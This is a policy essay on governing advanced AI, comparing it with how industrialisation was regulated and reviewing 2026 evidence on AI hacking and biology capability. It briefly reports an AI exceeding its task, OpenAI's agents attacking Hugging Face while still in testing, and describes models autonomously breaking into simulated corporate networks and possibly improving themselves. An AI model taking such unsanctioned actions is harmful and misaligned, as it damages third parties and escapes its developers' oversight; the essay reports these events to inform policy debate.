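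Critics have questioned whether rivals could identify a dangerous AI project and respond in time. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that counting chips and data centres could miss a breakthrough in algorithms, and that a state might attack a harmless project by mistake. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that intelligence recursion is too late a trigger because it could leave rivals too little time to respond.

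Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that a serious intelligence service could keep track of a big AI project, because such projects have many employees and imperfect security, and that deterrence can work without a perfectly precise red line. Both points have some force, since Soviet spies got inside the Manhattan Project and Cold War governments were often vague about what would make them use nuclear weapons. But the point about spies depends on AI companies staying easy to penetrate, and Washington is pressing them to improve their security, which would make it harder for Chinese spies to learn enough to reassure Beijing.

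Vagueness is also riskier when the first response is secret sabotage. A training run can fail because of a bug, a faulty cable or a foreign agent, and its owner may not know which. Hendrycks and his colleagues are probably right that the threat of sabotage exists, and it may make governments more cautious. But that is a weak reason to rely on the threat for stability, and rivals would do better to discuss what would alarm them.

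### Diplomacy in late 2026

The United States and China have started talking about AI but have not agreed to any inspections. When Trump hosted Xi Jinping, China's president, at the White House in September, the two governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The main difference between them is that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name.

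The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" and that AI should not take major military action autonomously. The Chinese account was less specific. According to the state news agency Xinhua, Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). Neither account includes a way for one army to check the other.

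The incident channel is more like the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, than like the IAEA. It might be most useful in the situation that makes deterrence by sabotage dangerous, when a government's systems are under attack and it needs to know whether this is an accident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that one likely reason to use it would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. But he pointed out that each government must first require its companies to report serious incidents, and the two must then agree which ones are serious enough to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September summit's limited results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

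Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wants to go much further, with a treaty between the United States and China. It would ban AI that improves itself without human training, add protections against using AI to make biological or nuclear weapons, and include international oversight and controls at data centres. He told CBS in September that winning an AI war would be like winning a nuclear war, a catastrophe for civilisation, as El Diario NY's *Ro Khanna pide a Trump y Xi un acuerdo* (2026) reports. He also wrote to the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI to ask, among other things, whether they would accept inspections by a non-governmental agency if the two countries signed a treaty.

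Khanna argues that China has its own reasons to agree, because a closed society has even more to fear from AI that escapes control. "China doesn't want to lose control over AI models either," he said, according to IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty*. That is plausible, and a similar shared interest made the Non-Proliferation Treaty possible. But his ban would be harder to verify than a limit on compute. Inspectors can count chips and estimate how many calculations a training run used. To enforce the ban, they would have to establish how much of the research people had done, in companies where people and AI systems already work together.

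The treaty also lacks support. VirasoroVirtual's *Ro Khanna pide un tratado entre EE.UU. y China* (2026), which draws on reporting by The Verge, reports that Khanna thinks a treaty is unlikely soon, and that John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the China committee, doubts that China would comply. Stan's *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (2026) reports that Khanna has meanwhile proposed a working group of American and Chinese experts, and a domestic bill that would ban self-improving AI until the United States has federal safeguards. The bill would not need China's agreement, but it would bind only the United States.

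Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, is trying to bring in more countries. On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that AI was at a "tipping point" and that Britain would use its G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* lists four principles. People should be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong; developers should be open about risks and report incidents; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks; and AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors. The AI Security Institute was due to publish proposed standards before the G20 met in Miami in December.

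The principle about independent experts could develop into inspection, but it doesn't yet specify who would choose the experts, what they could see or what would happen if a government refused them. The summit for signing the compact isn't until November 2027, and Burnham himself said that waiting until then would be too slow. Britain has an institute that can do some of the technical work. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that its American counterpart gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget.

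Trump has shown no interest in a binding agreement. On the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, he called AI the greatest transformation since the Industrial Revolution and told Asian and Pacific leaders that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation" of it (The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026)). Bessent said the United States would go on restricting sales of advanced chips to China. Trump still thinks his country is ahead and wants to keep it there, which is roughly the position Washington took on the bomb in 1946. In a work covered by Hatz's review, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that a broad agreement is unlikely until the major powers agree on what a stable balance in AI would look like and see a benefit in holding back together.

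## Why compare AI to industrialisation, and how was industrialisation governed?

In Shenzhen, Trump compared AI to the Industrial Revolution to argue against global regulation. Dwarkesh Patel uses the same comparison to make a narrower point, that a technology can transform the world without the government having to own it. He accepts that the law should forbid some uses of AI.

### What Patel's argument proves

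His argument on Dwarkesh Podcast is a reductio ad absurdum, which applies an opponent's principle to another case and shows that it leads to a conclusion nobody would accept. It runs roughly like this:

1. Suppose a state may take over any technology that matters enough, especially one that could produce terrible new weapons.
2. The Industrial Revolution mattered at least that much, and it led to aerial bombardment, chemical weapons and eventually the nuclear bomb.
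3. So governments would have been entitled to requisition any factory, dictate terms to its owner and ruin any business that refused.
4. Free societies did not govern industry that way, and they were right not to.
5. So a technology's importance does not entitle the state to take it over.

The argument is valid, and it is a good answer to anyone who thinks the government must run AI simply because AI will change everything. It is a weaker answer to Ben Thompson and Noah Smith, who fear that one company could become stronger than the state. No mill owner in 1820 could have beaten the British army, so the Industrial Revolution doesn't show how a government should deal with someone who could. Patel in effect accepts this when he concedes that a single company with an insurmountable lead should not stay private.

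Step 4 also needs more support than he gives it. Free societies can be wrong. Britain, for example, let small children work in cotton mills for about half a century before it enforced a limit. Whether free societies really left industry alone is also a factual question.

Patel says they dealt with the new weapons by "coming up with bans and regulations on those specific weaponizable use cases". Of his three examples, only chemical weapons, which treaties ban, fit this well. The leading powers own nuclear weapons and have tried to stop others from getting them. As for aerial bombardment, a declaration at the 1899 Hague peace conference banned dropping explosives from balloons, but only for five years. Several major powers did not sign the 1907 renewal, and air forces bombed cities in both world wars. The laws of war now restrict what bombers may hit, but any government may own them.

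### The theory of general-purpose technologies

In 1995, the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out the theory behind Patel's comparison. They wrote that most general-purpose technologies open up new opportunities rather than offer finished solutions (quoted in David and Wright, 1999, *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*). When such a technology improves, research in the industries that use it also becomes more productive, an effect they call "innovational complementarities". Electric motors, for example, saved factories some energy but also let engineers design better factories.

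Private firms may therefore invest too little. Suppose a better motor would cost its maker £1 million to develop. Ten industries would each spend £50,000 adapting their plants to it and gain £200,000, for a combined net gain of £1.5 million. After subtracting the development cost, the economy would be £500,000 better off. But if the maker could capture only half of the £1.5 million, it would lose £250,000, so it wouldn't develop the motor.

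The theory supports Patel in one respect. Much of the benefit of a technology comes from people in particular trades working out how to use it, so a ministry that rationed access would prevent inventions that nobody had yet thought of. But the theory also leaves a role for government, which can help by being a large and reliable customer, as the US armed forces were for early microchips. The theory doesn't cover how dangerous a technology is.

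David and Wright worry that economists use the label "general-purpose technology" too freely. One published list runs from the waterwheel to lasers and the internet, and even includes the factory system. They doubt that human history contains so many separate technological revolutions. Calling AI a general-purpose technology therefore doesn't settle much about how it will spread or how to govern it.

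### Why factories took forty years to electrify

In the late twentieth century, economists could not understand why inventions in computing and communications had raised measured productivity so little. David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, looked for an answer in the history of electricity. Light bulbs were on sale by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881. But according to History News Network's *It took decades for the economic impact of electricity to become clear*, an observer in 1900 would have found little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient.

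Much of the delay came from how steam-powered factories worked. An engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried the power down to the machines. When factory owners first bought electric motors, many of them kept the shafts and used each motor to drive a group of machines. The larger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, a change that *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) traces from 1880 to 1930. Without heavy shafts overhead, a factory could be a light, single-storey building with its machines in the order the work required. Staff could also alter one department without shutting down the rest.

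Owners were slow to do this because their old plants still worked and replacing them did not pay. Electricity supplied just over half of the power in American manufacturing in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929. Over that decade, manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital grew more than 5% a year, according to David and Wright. It had grown less than 1% a year for about three decades before that. After ten years, the same inputs produce about 10% more at 1% annual growth and about 63% more at 5%.

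Technology was only part of the cause. The end of mass immigration from Europe had made labour more expensive, which gave employers a reason to reorganise. Electricity had also become cheaper, as regional power companies built bigger stations and connected their networks. State governments regulated those companies, which had largely escaped the control of individual towns. So even electricity, the textbook general-purpose technology, reached factories through an industry whose prices the states supervised.

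Steam was also slow to raise productivity. According to an IMF article (2025), the economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that the gains came only after 1830, because steam-powered industries were at first a small part of the economy. The Stanford economist Charles Jones expects something similar of AI. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), he thinks AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era but will add only modestly to growth in the medium term.

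### "AI as Normal Technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base their view of AI policy on this history in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". By "normal" they mean that people should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, and they expect it to have profound effects. In slides of the same name, based on the essay, Narayanan divides the path from invention to diffusion into four stages. Researchers develop a capability, such as a language model. Companies turn it into a product, such as a code editor. Early users learn what it can do for them, and finally people, organisations and laws adapt to it.

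Each stage has its own speed limit, and a better model mostly speeds up the first. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of the delay are clear. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish deployment from diffusion in a September 2025 guide to the essay, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. A company can deploy a new capability to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but it diffuses only as people start using it. Nearly a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day.

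That example also shows how quickly a barrier can fall. The guide reports that use of thinking models rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model for users. Changing a menu is much easier than rebuilding a factory, so the history of electric motors is a better comparison for AI in hospitals and courts than for AI in software.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that "benefits and risks are realized when AI is deployed, not when it is developed." On this view, governments can act at many points and can worry less about how fast the models improve. Their position is close to Patel's, though they put more weight on resilience than on bans.

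The conclusion is more convincing for jobs than for attacks. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves note in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to change how it works. Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. Some risks also arise before deployment. OpenAI was still testing its agents when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

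*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that a transformation can be slow and still differ in kind from earlier ones. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept that about AI's distant future, since they don't claim to predict what comes after the world their essay describes. They also admit that their whole thesis may be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems learn to improve themselves.

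### Britain tries to keep its machines at home

One of Britain's first policies on industrial technology was an early form of non-proliferation. From 1718 it was a crime to recruit skilled workers in certain trades to work abroad, and a worker who ignored an official warning to come home could lose his property and his rights as a British subject. Later Acts, most of them passed between 1750 and 1786, banned exports of textile machinery and many other industrial tools.

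Britain's bans did not stop knowledge of textile machinery from spreading abroad. Samuel Slater, who had served his apprenticeship in a Derbyshire cotton mill, sailed for the United States in 1789 without any drawings. By the end of 1790 he had spinning machines running in Rhode Island, which he and local craftsmen had built largely from memory. William Cockerill, a Lancashire mechanic, was building wool-spinning machines in what is now Belgium by 1799. The bans may have slowed the spread, since a machine was hard to copy without somebody who had worked with one.

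Parliament lifted the ban on emigration in 1824. It kept the ban on exporting machinery for longer, although from 1825 the Board of Trade could license exceptions, much as the US Commerce Department now considers sales of Nvidia's H200 case by case. Machine-makers complained that they were losing customers to foreign rivals and smugglers. Many cotton manufacturers wanted to keep the ban because those customers competed with them. Parliament lifted it in 1843, as the machine-makers wanted.

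Patel leaves this episode out. It doesn't fit his account, because these laws restricted the technology itself rather than harmful uses of it. But it supports his suspicion of control, since the laws mainly protected one group of British businesses and failed to keep the technology in Britain.

### Exploding steamboats

High-pressure steam engines were light and cheap, so they were popular on American rivers, but their boilers often blew up. An 1848 federal estimate put the toll since 1816 at 233 steamboat explosions and 2,562 deaths.

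Congress first legislated on steamboat safety in July 1838, a few months after the *Moselle* exploded at Cincinnati and killed well over a hundred people. The Act relied mainly on punishment and liability. If a boiler exploded, courts would presume the owner negligent unless he could show otherwise. Captains and engineers whose misconduct killed somebody could go to prison for manslaughter. The Act also required inspections, but it didn't say how to test a boiler or what an inspector needed to know, and the owner paid the inspector's fee.

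The explosions continued. Captains already had strong reasons to prevent them on their own boats, and the threat of prison did not help them judge whether a boiler was sound.

A second Act, in 1852, dealt with the causes. Inspectors had to test each boiler every year by filling it with water at one and a half times its working pressure, so that a weak one would burst without scalding anybody. The Act set a maximum working pressure and required makers to stamp their boiler plate and engineers and pilots to get licences. The Act also created a federal inspection service under nine supervising inspectors. Senator Robert Stockton of New Jersey asked whether a man's property was still his own once a federal officer controlled it. Congress passed the Act anyway, and deaths from explosions on passenger steamboats fell sharply over the next few years.

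The Act left out freight boats and ferries until Congress extended the system in 1871, and officials could ignore the rules. In April 1865 the *Sultana*, whose certificate allowed 376 passengers, left Vicksburg with more than 2,000 people on board and a hastily patched boiler. Its boilers exploded, and more than 1,100 people died.

On land, private companies did much of the boiler inspection. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, examined the boilers it insured because it would have to pay if one exploded. But factory owners didn't have to buy insurance, and most of the country had no law requiring inspections. In 1905 a boiler explosion destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. Massachusetts then wrote detailed boiler rules, and in 1914 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers adopted a national code, which states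 gradually turned into law.

### Factories and fumes

Britain's early Factory Acts show that restrictions can do little without inspectors. Acts of 1802 and 1819 limited children's hours in cotton mills but left enforcement to local magistrates, and mill owners mostly ignored the limits. The Act of 1833 banned children under nine from most textile mills, limited those under 13 to 48 hours a week and appointed four inspectors. They could enter a mill whenever it was running, question the workers and prosecute the owner.

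Four inspectors covered about 3,000 mills. England did not yet register births, so doctors had to judge from a child's appearance whether he had turned nine. Enforcement was patchy, but the inspectors' reports gave Parliament evidence it had previously lacked. An Act of 1844 made owners fence dangerous machinery, and later Acts extended regulation to more industries, but none of these laws stopped anyone from building a mill.

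The Alkali Act of 1863 dealt with air pollution. Factories made soda, which glassmakers and soap-makers needed, by a process that gave off hydrochloric acid gas, which killed trees and crops for miles around. Neighbours could sue, but in a town with a dozen of these factories, it was hard to prove whose gas had done the damage.

The Act required every alkali works to capture at least 95% of its acid gas. Owners could choose the method, and they already had an effective one, which was to absorb the gas in water inside a tower. The first inspector, the chemist Robert Angus Smith, soon reported that on average less than 2% was escaping. But as the industry grew, the 5% that works were allowed to release could add up to as much pollution as before. The works also gave off harmful gases that the Act did not cover. In 1874 Parliament limited how much acid each cubic foot of escaping gas could contain,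 and told owners to use the "best practicable means" of preventing the other emissions.

Liability worked better where victims could identify who had caused the harm. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), a mill owner's new reservoir flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The House of Lords made him pay even though he had not been careless himself, because he had brought something dangerous on to his land and it had escaped.

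### Explosives

Explosives are the closest industrial parallel to dual-use AI, because miners and railway builders needed them and murderers could use them. In 1869, without waiting for anyone to misuse them, Parliament banned making, importing or selling nitroglycerine without a licence. The Explosives Act of 1875 followed several accidents, including the explosion of a gunpowder barge on the Regent's Canal in London. Under the Act, people could make explosives only in a licensed factory and store them only in licensed or registered places. Each factory's licence set out its layout and how much material each building could hold. Chemists could still make small amounts for experiments.

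Parliament passed a much broader criminal law on explosives only in 1883, during an Irish republican bombing campaign. That April, police in Birmingham found that a man calling himself Alfred Whitehead was secretly making nitroglycerine behind a paint and wallpaper shop. An employee of his chemical supplier had become suspicious of how much glycerine he was buying. The Explosive Substances Act, passed within days, made it a crime to cause a dangerous explosion, plot one or possess explosives without a lawful purpose.

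Whitehead ignored the licensing law. But because he couldn't just buy explosives, he had to make them, which gave a supplier the chance to notice. Licensing and the criminal law worked better together than either would have alone.

American law eventually treated bomb-making instructions differently from explosives. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that after the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to post any bomb-making information online. The version that became law applied only to people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. Federal law had already required makers and dealers of explosives to have licences for 25 years. AI model weights resemble both in some ways. People can copy them as easily as instructions, but a model can also do some of the work that instructions leave to the reader.

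Kapoor and Narayanan add that dynamite attacks led to more FBI surveillance. This is awkward for Patel, who wants to prevent a surveillance state. Police enforcing a ban on a harmful use have to watch anyone who might be planning it, whereas explosives inspectors mostly watch factories and shops.

### Command in wartime

In both world wars, free societies did much of what Patel presents as absurd. The British government took control of the railways in August 1914, left their managers in place to run them and guaranteed the owners their pre-war profits. In March 1915 Parliament let the government take over almost any factory or direct its work towards war production. By 1918 the Ministry of Munitions owned more than 200 factories and supervised some 20,000 private ones, where strikes were illegal and the ministry limited profits. In May 1940 Parliament went further and let the government direct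 people and property as it saw fit.

The US government ran the country's railways from December 1917 until March 1920. In 1942 it stopped production of civilian cars so that factories could make tanks and aircraft. Its powers extended even to retail. In April 1944 soldiers carried the chairman of Montgomery Ward, a mail-order retailer, out of his Chicago office after the company defied an order in a labour dispute.

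Patel could reply that these were emergencies, and he would mostly be right. Legislatures granted the main powers, governments paid compensation, and the owners generally got their property back. But control could lead to permanent state ownership. Britain returned its railways in 1921, took control of them again in 1939 and nationalised them in 1948.

In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress or the Constitution. Truman had argued that a strike would endanger American troops in Korea. Justice Hugo Black noted that Congress had considered giving presidents the power to make such seizures in 1947 and had refused. Two statutes did allow seizures under certain conditions, but the government admitted that it had not met them. In a concurring opinion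 that later courts have relied on heavily, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when he acts with Congress's approval and weakest when he acts against its will.

The steelworkers then went on strike for about seven weeks. Even after the ruling, Congress could have passed a law authorising a takeover of the mills, and it could do the same for AI companies.

In peacetime, governments also let private companies make some of the most powerful weapons of the age. Vickers and Armstrong in Britain and Krupp in Germany built battleships or heavy guns and sold them abroad. A British royal commission considered nationalising the arms industry in 1935 and 1936 and advised against a complete state monopoly, while France nationalised part of its own in 1936. This is some evidence against Thompson's claim that no state would tolerate a private maker of decisive weapons. But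 a shipyard had no navy to crew the battleships it built, whereas a company with the robot armies that Patel imagines would not need people to fight for it.

### Why so few of these laws were end-use bans

Patel is right that free societies did not put industry as a whole under permanent state command. They did ban harmful uses, but most of the laws that made industry safer applied at an earlier stage, to boilers, factories, chemical processes or the sale of materials.

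Most industrial harm was accidental, and forbidding an accident does little to prevent it. Bans on harmful acts are better suited to deliberate harm, and Parliament combined them with licensing even against bombers. An AI system that attacks a company during a test is more like a bursting boiler than a bomber, because nobody intends the result. A law against launching cyberattacks might lead to punishment afterwards, but it wouldn't help the developer check whether the test environment was secure.

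Patel's main objection to AI regulation is that terms such as "catastrophic risk" and "autonomy risk" could mean whatever a government wants them to mean. The industrial laws suggest a partial answer, which is to set standards that inspectors can measure. Alkali works had to capture 95% of their acid gas, and a president who disliked a steamboat owner's politics had little room to fail a boiler that held its pressure in a water test. The later standard of "best practicable means" left more to the inspector's judgment, but British inspectors used it for over a century without becoming tools of tyranny. Regulators don't yet have a test as simple for AI models, so Patel's worry is stronger for AI than it would have been for boilers.

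Kapoor and Narayanan judge how drastic an intervention is by asking whether it acts on harm that hasn't happened yet, burdens people who aren't responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal process of making law. The Steamboat Act of 1852 does well on all three tests, because Congress passed it after thousands of deaths and it restricted the people whose boilers were exploding. Truman's seizure of the steel mills fails the third test. Licensing explosives partly fails the second, because it burdened honest manufacturers to stop bombers as well as accidents, but few people now think it was a mistake.

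People died in boiler explosions while Congress waited for proof of harm. Robert Fulton started the first successful commercial steamboat service in 1807, and Congress took 45 years to pass a law that made boilers much safer. The country could survive learning that slowly because each explosion killed, at worst, the people on and around one boat.

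## Where does the industrialisation comparison break down?

Frontier AI changes much faster than steamboat boilers did, and one person may be able to do far more damage with it. Models also have abilities their developers did not expect, and sometimes do things nobody told them to do.

### How fast AI is improving

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, times skilled people on a range of tasks, then estimates how long a task can be before a model fails at it half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the results for programming. GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT in 2022, could do tasks that take a programmer about 30 seconds. GPT-4 reached four minutes in March 2023, GPT-5 three hours in August 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 twelve hours in February 2026.

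*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's figures in November. The best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). In January, METR (2026) had put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days (4.3 months).

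Doubling every 3.6 months means growing tenfold in a year. If Congress took three years to pass a law, the length of task AI can do would double ten times in the meantime, from 40 hours to about 41,000, or 20 years of one person's work. The trend may well not last that long. Britain took 31 years to get from its first Factory Act to one with inspectors, but the dangers of a cotton mill hardly changed in that time.

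The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found a similar trend in hacking. In December 2025 it estimated that the length of the hacking tasks that models could complete alone was doubling every eight months, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that by May 2026 progress was faster than earlier projections.

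All these numbers are rough. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model could already do some of the hardest tasks in the test. METR's tasks are also mostly self-contained, with answers a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in November METR tried some tasks that need judgment, such as designing a new test for AI models, and its staff didn't find any of the models' designs useful.

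Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such tests badly overstate what AI can do at work. He cites data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI, which show models completing much shorter tasks. Between June and October, the length of the research tasks that OpenAI's models could complete 80% of the time also grew far more slowly than forecasts based on METR's chart implied.

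Naam is probably right about most jobs, where people often disagree about whether somebody has done the work well. Hacking is different because an attacker either gets into a system or doesn't. A model can practise tasks with such clear results millions of times, so tests with checkable answers are a better guide to what it could do for a hacker than for a manager.

AI may also be speeding up its own development. METR spent months inside Anthropic and concluded that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's help with the research probably explained most of the change. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi treats this as a sign that AI might soon improve itself without people, but notes that before METR published, Anthropic removed the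 analysis of what might slow this down. Factories also built machines for other factories, but engineers still had to design those machines.

### How fast people adopt it

Businesses adopt AI much more slowly than developers improve it. Almost four years after ChatGPT came out, only 22% of American firms told the Census Bureau they use AI, up from 18% eight months earlier. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok reported these figures in August 2026.

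At that rate, AI adoption rises by six percentage points a year, about twice as fast as electricity's share of factory power rose in the 1920s. But a firm can count as an AI user if it uses AI for one small job, whereas the electricity figures measured how much of the factories' power had become electric. Electrification would also have looked fast if it had been measured by counting every factory with at least one electric light.

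The wider economy also looks fairly normal. The journalist Derek Thompson noted in May that American growth was average, unemployment was below 5% and the number of radiologists was still rising. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), he quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who says AI working unsupervised cannot yet do the whole of any job that existed in 2022.

The comparison with electricity still works quite well for jobs and productivity, but slow adoption harms security because attackers don't have to wait for everyone else to adopt AI. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) now tells organisations to fix vulnerabilities "within hours, not days", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Few organisations that took years to try a chatbot will fix vulnerabilities that quickly.

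### What one person can do

In the industrial age, killing on a large scale took an army and the factories behind it. A battleship needed a shipyard, a steelworks and a crew of hundreds. One man could make nitroglycerine behind a shop, as Alfred Whitehead did in Birmingham, but he could blow up a few buildings at most.

Noah Smith and Dario Amodei think AI could break this link between a group's size and the damage it can do. In a passage that Noahpinion quotes, Amodei writes that mass destruction requires both motive and ability, and that few people have had the ability. If a model supplied the missing expertise, society could no longer rely on murderous people lacking that ability.

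The best direct test of this in biology is a randomised trial from summer 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Hong and colleagues gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a series of tasks similar to those involved in recreating a virus. About half could use AI models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those without.

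These percentages represent four people in one group and five in the other, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the true completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have found a statistically significant difference only about one time in four. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but their range of 0.74 to 2.62 includes no benefit.

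The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not give ordinary people a virologist's skills. It provides little evidence about people who already have some training, who need less help and might be more dangerous. It also provides little evidence about the models of late 2026, and no comparable trial of those seems to be public.

According to Transformer, AISI found that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus as those with only the internet. AISI also found that novices could carry out some hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that models were better than people with doctorates at working out why an experiment had gone wrong.

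These results don't necessarily conflict with the trial, because writing a plan is easier than carrying it out. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan stress that an attacker still needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skill that is hard to learn from text. The trial suggests practical skill was still a serious obstacle in 2025. It will become a smaller obstacle if models get better at correcting a novice's mistakes as he makes them.

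### What AI can do in a simulated attack

AISI has much more recent evidence about hacking. It builds copies of company networks, gives a model a starting point inside and a goal, and tests whether the model can reach the goal without human help. In April 2026 it tested Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small company. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* quotes AISI's conclusion that the model could attack "small, weakly defended" networks. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against good defences.

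By May, a version of Mythos Preview had solved The Last Ones in six out of ten attempts. It was also the first model to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in three out of ten attempts.

AISI then spent five months building a harder network called Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it, but on 1 December it announced that two had. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the network as a simulated research company with stronger security and no deliberate weaknesses. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, and that a technical fault cut short another. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run.

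No industrial weapon let one person attempt attacks on the scale that GPT-6.2 Astra could allow. The model succeeded in all 12 test runs, so its true success rate in these conditions is unlikely to be below about 78%. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. At the median price, one person could attempt a thousand such attacks for $168,000.

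But the test left out much of what a real attacker would face. AISI switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. The network had automatic protection but no security staff to notice and respond to the attack, and a mistake in its setup gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. AISI also turned off one of Windows' protections because it did not work well in the simulation. Breaking into an office network is unlikely to kill anyone, though an attack on a hospital could.

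The NCSC's Peter Haigh said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that it could get past a competent security team. But he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British companies' networks, because many are less secure than Zero Energy. Engadget reports that an AI-powered attack had already disabled some online services at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions for days.

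For now, the public can use the Astra models only with the safeguards on. That may matter less once other developers release open-weight models with similar abilities, because users can remove or weaken the safeguards in such models. Enter.co's *Ciberataques con inteligencia artificial* reports the NCSC's estimate that open-weight models are four to six months behind the frontier, so they could catch up during 2027.

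### Abilities that developers did not expect

Derek Thompson's objection to the industrial comparison, which Kapoor and Narayanan report in their reply to him, is that AI brings dangers that even its developers don't know about until they appear. Cars changed the world, he writes, but "they did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses." He thinks this justifies "extraordinary" rules that could stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous. He accepts the comparison as an account of jobs, and he agrees that new technologies usually cause a period of chaos before the law catches up, as American meatpacking and coal mining did.

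AISI's failed prediction about Zero Energy supports the first half of his argument. Its staff had designed the test and could try earlier models on it, yet they were wrong about what models could do within the same year. AISI also said the models had behaved in new ways and could probably do more than the test had shown.

Kapoor and Narayanan answer that powerful technologies always have effects that nobody predicted. In their guide to AI as Normal Technology, they give cars and social media as examples. They say the surprises come from how people use a technology, so studying the technology alone would not reveal them. Few people expected chatbots to become companions or to feed some users' delusions, and the use of AI to manipulate elections, which many did expect, has not happened in the way they feared.

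This is true, but it partly answers a different point. Carmakers did not foresee suburbs or traffic jams, but they knew roughly how fast their cars could go. AI developers train a model first and then test it to find out what it can do. The surprise Thompson has in mind can therefore come from the product itself, before anyone has bought it.

Kapoor and Narayanan's better reply comes from the history of computer security. When worms first spread across the internet, attackers were so far ahead of defenders that 15-year-olds could take down major shopping sites and search engines. Programmers later built tools that could search software for flaws on a scale no human could match, and released them for free. Defenders gained more from these tools than attackers did, partly because they had better access to the systems they were testing. Governments did not have to restrict computers or ban the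 tools.

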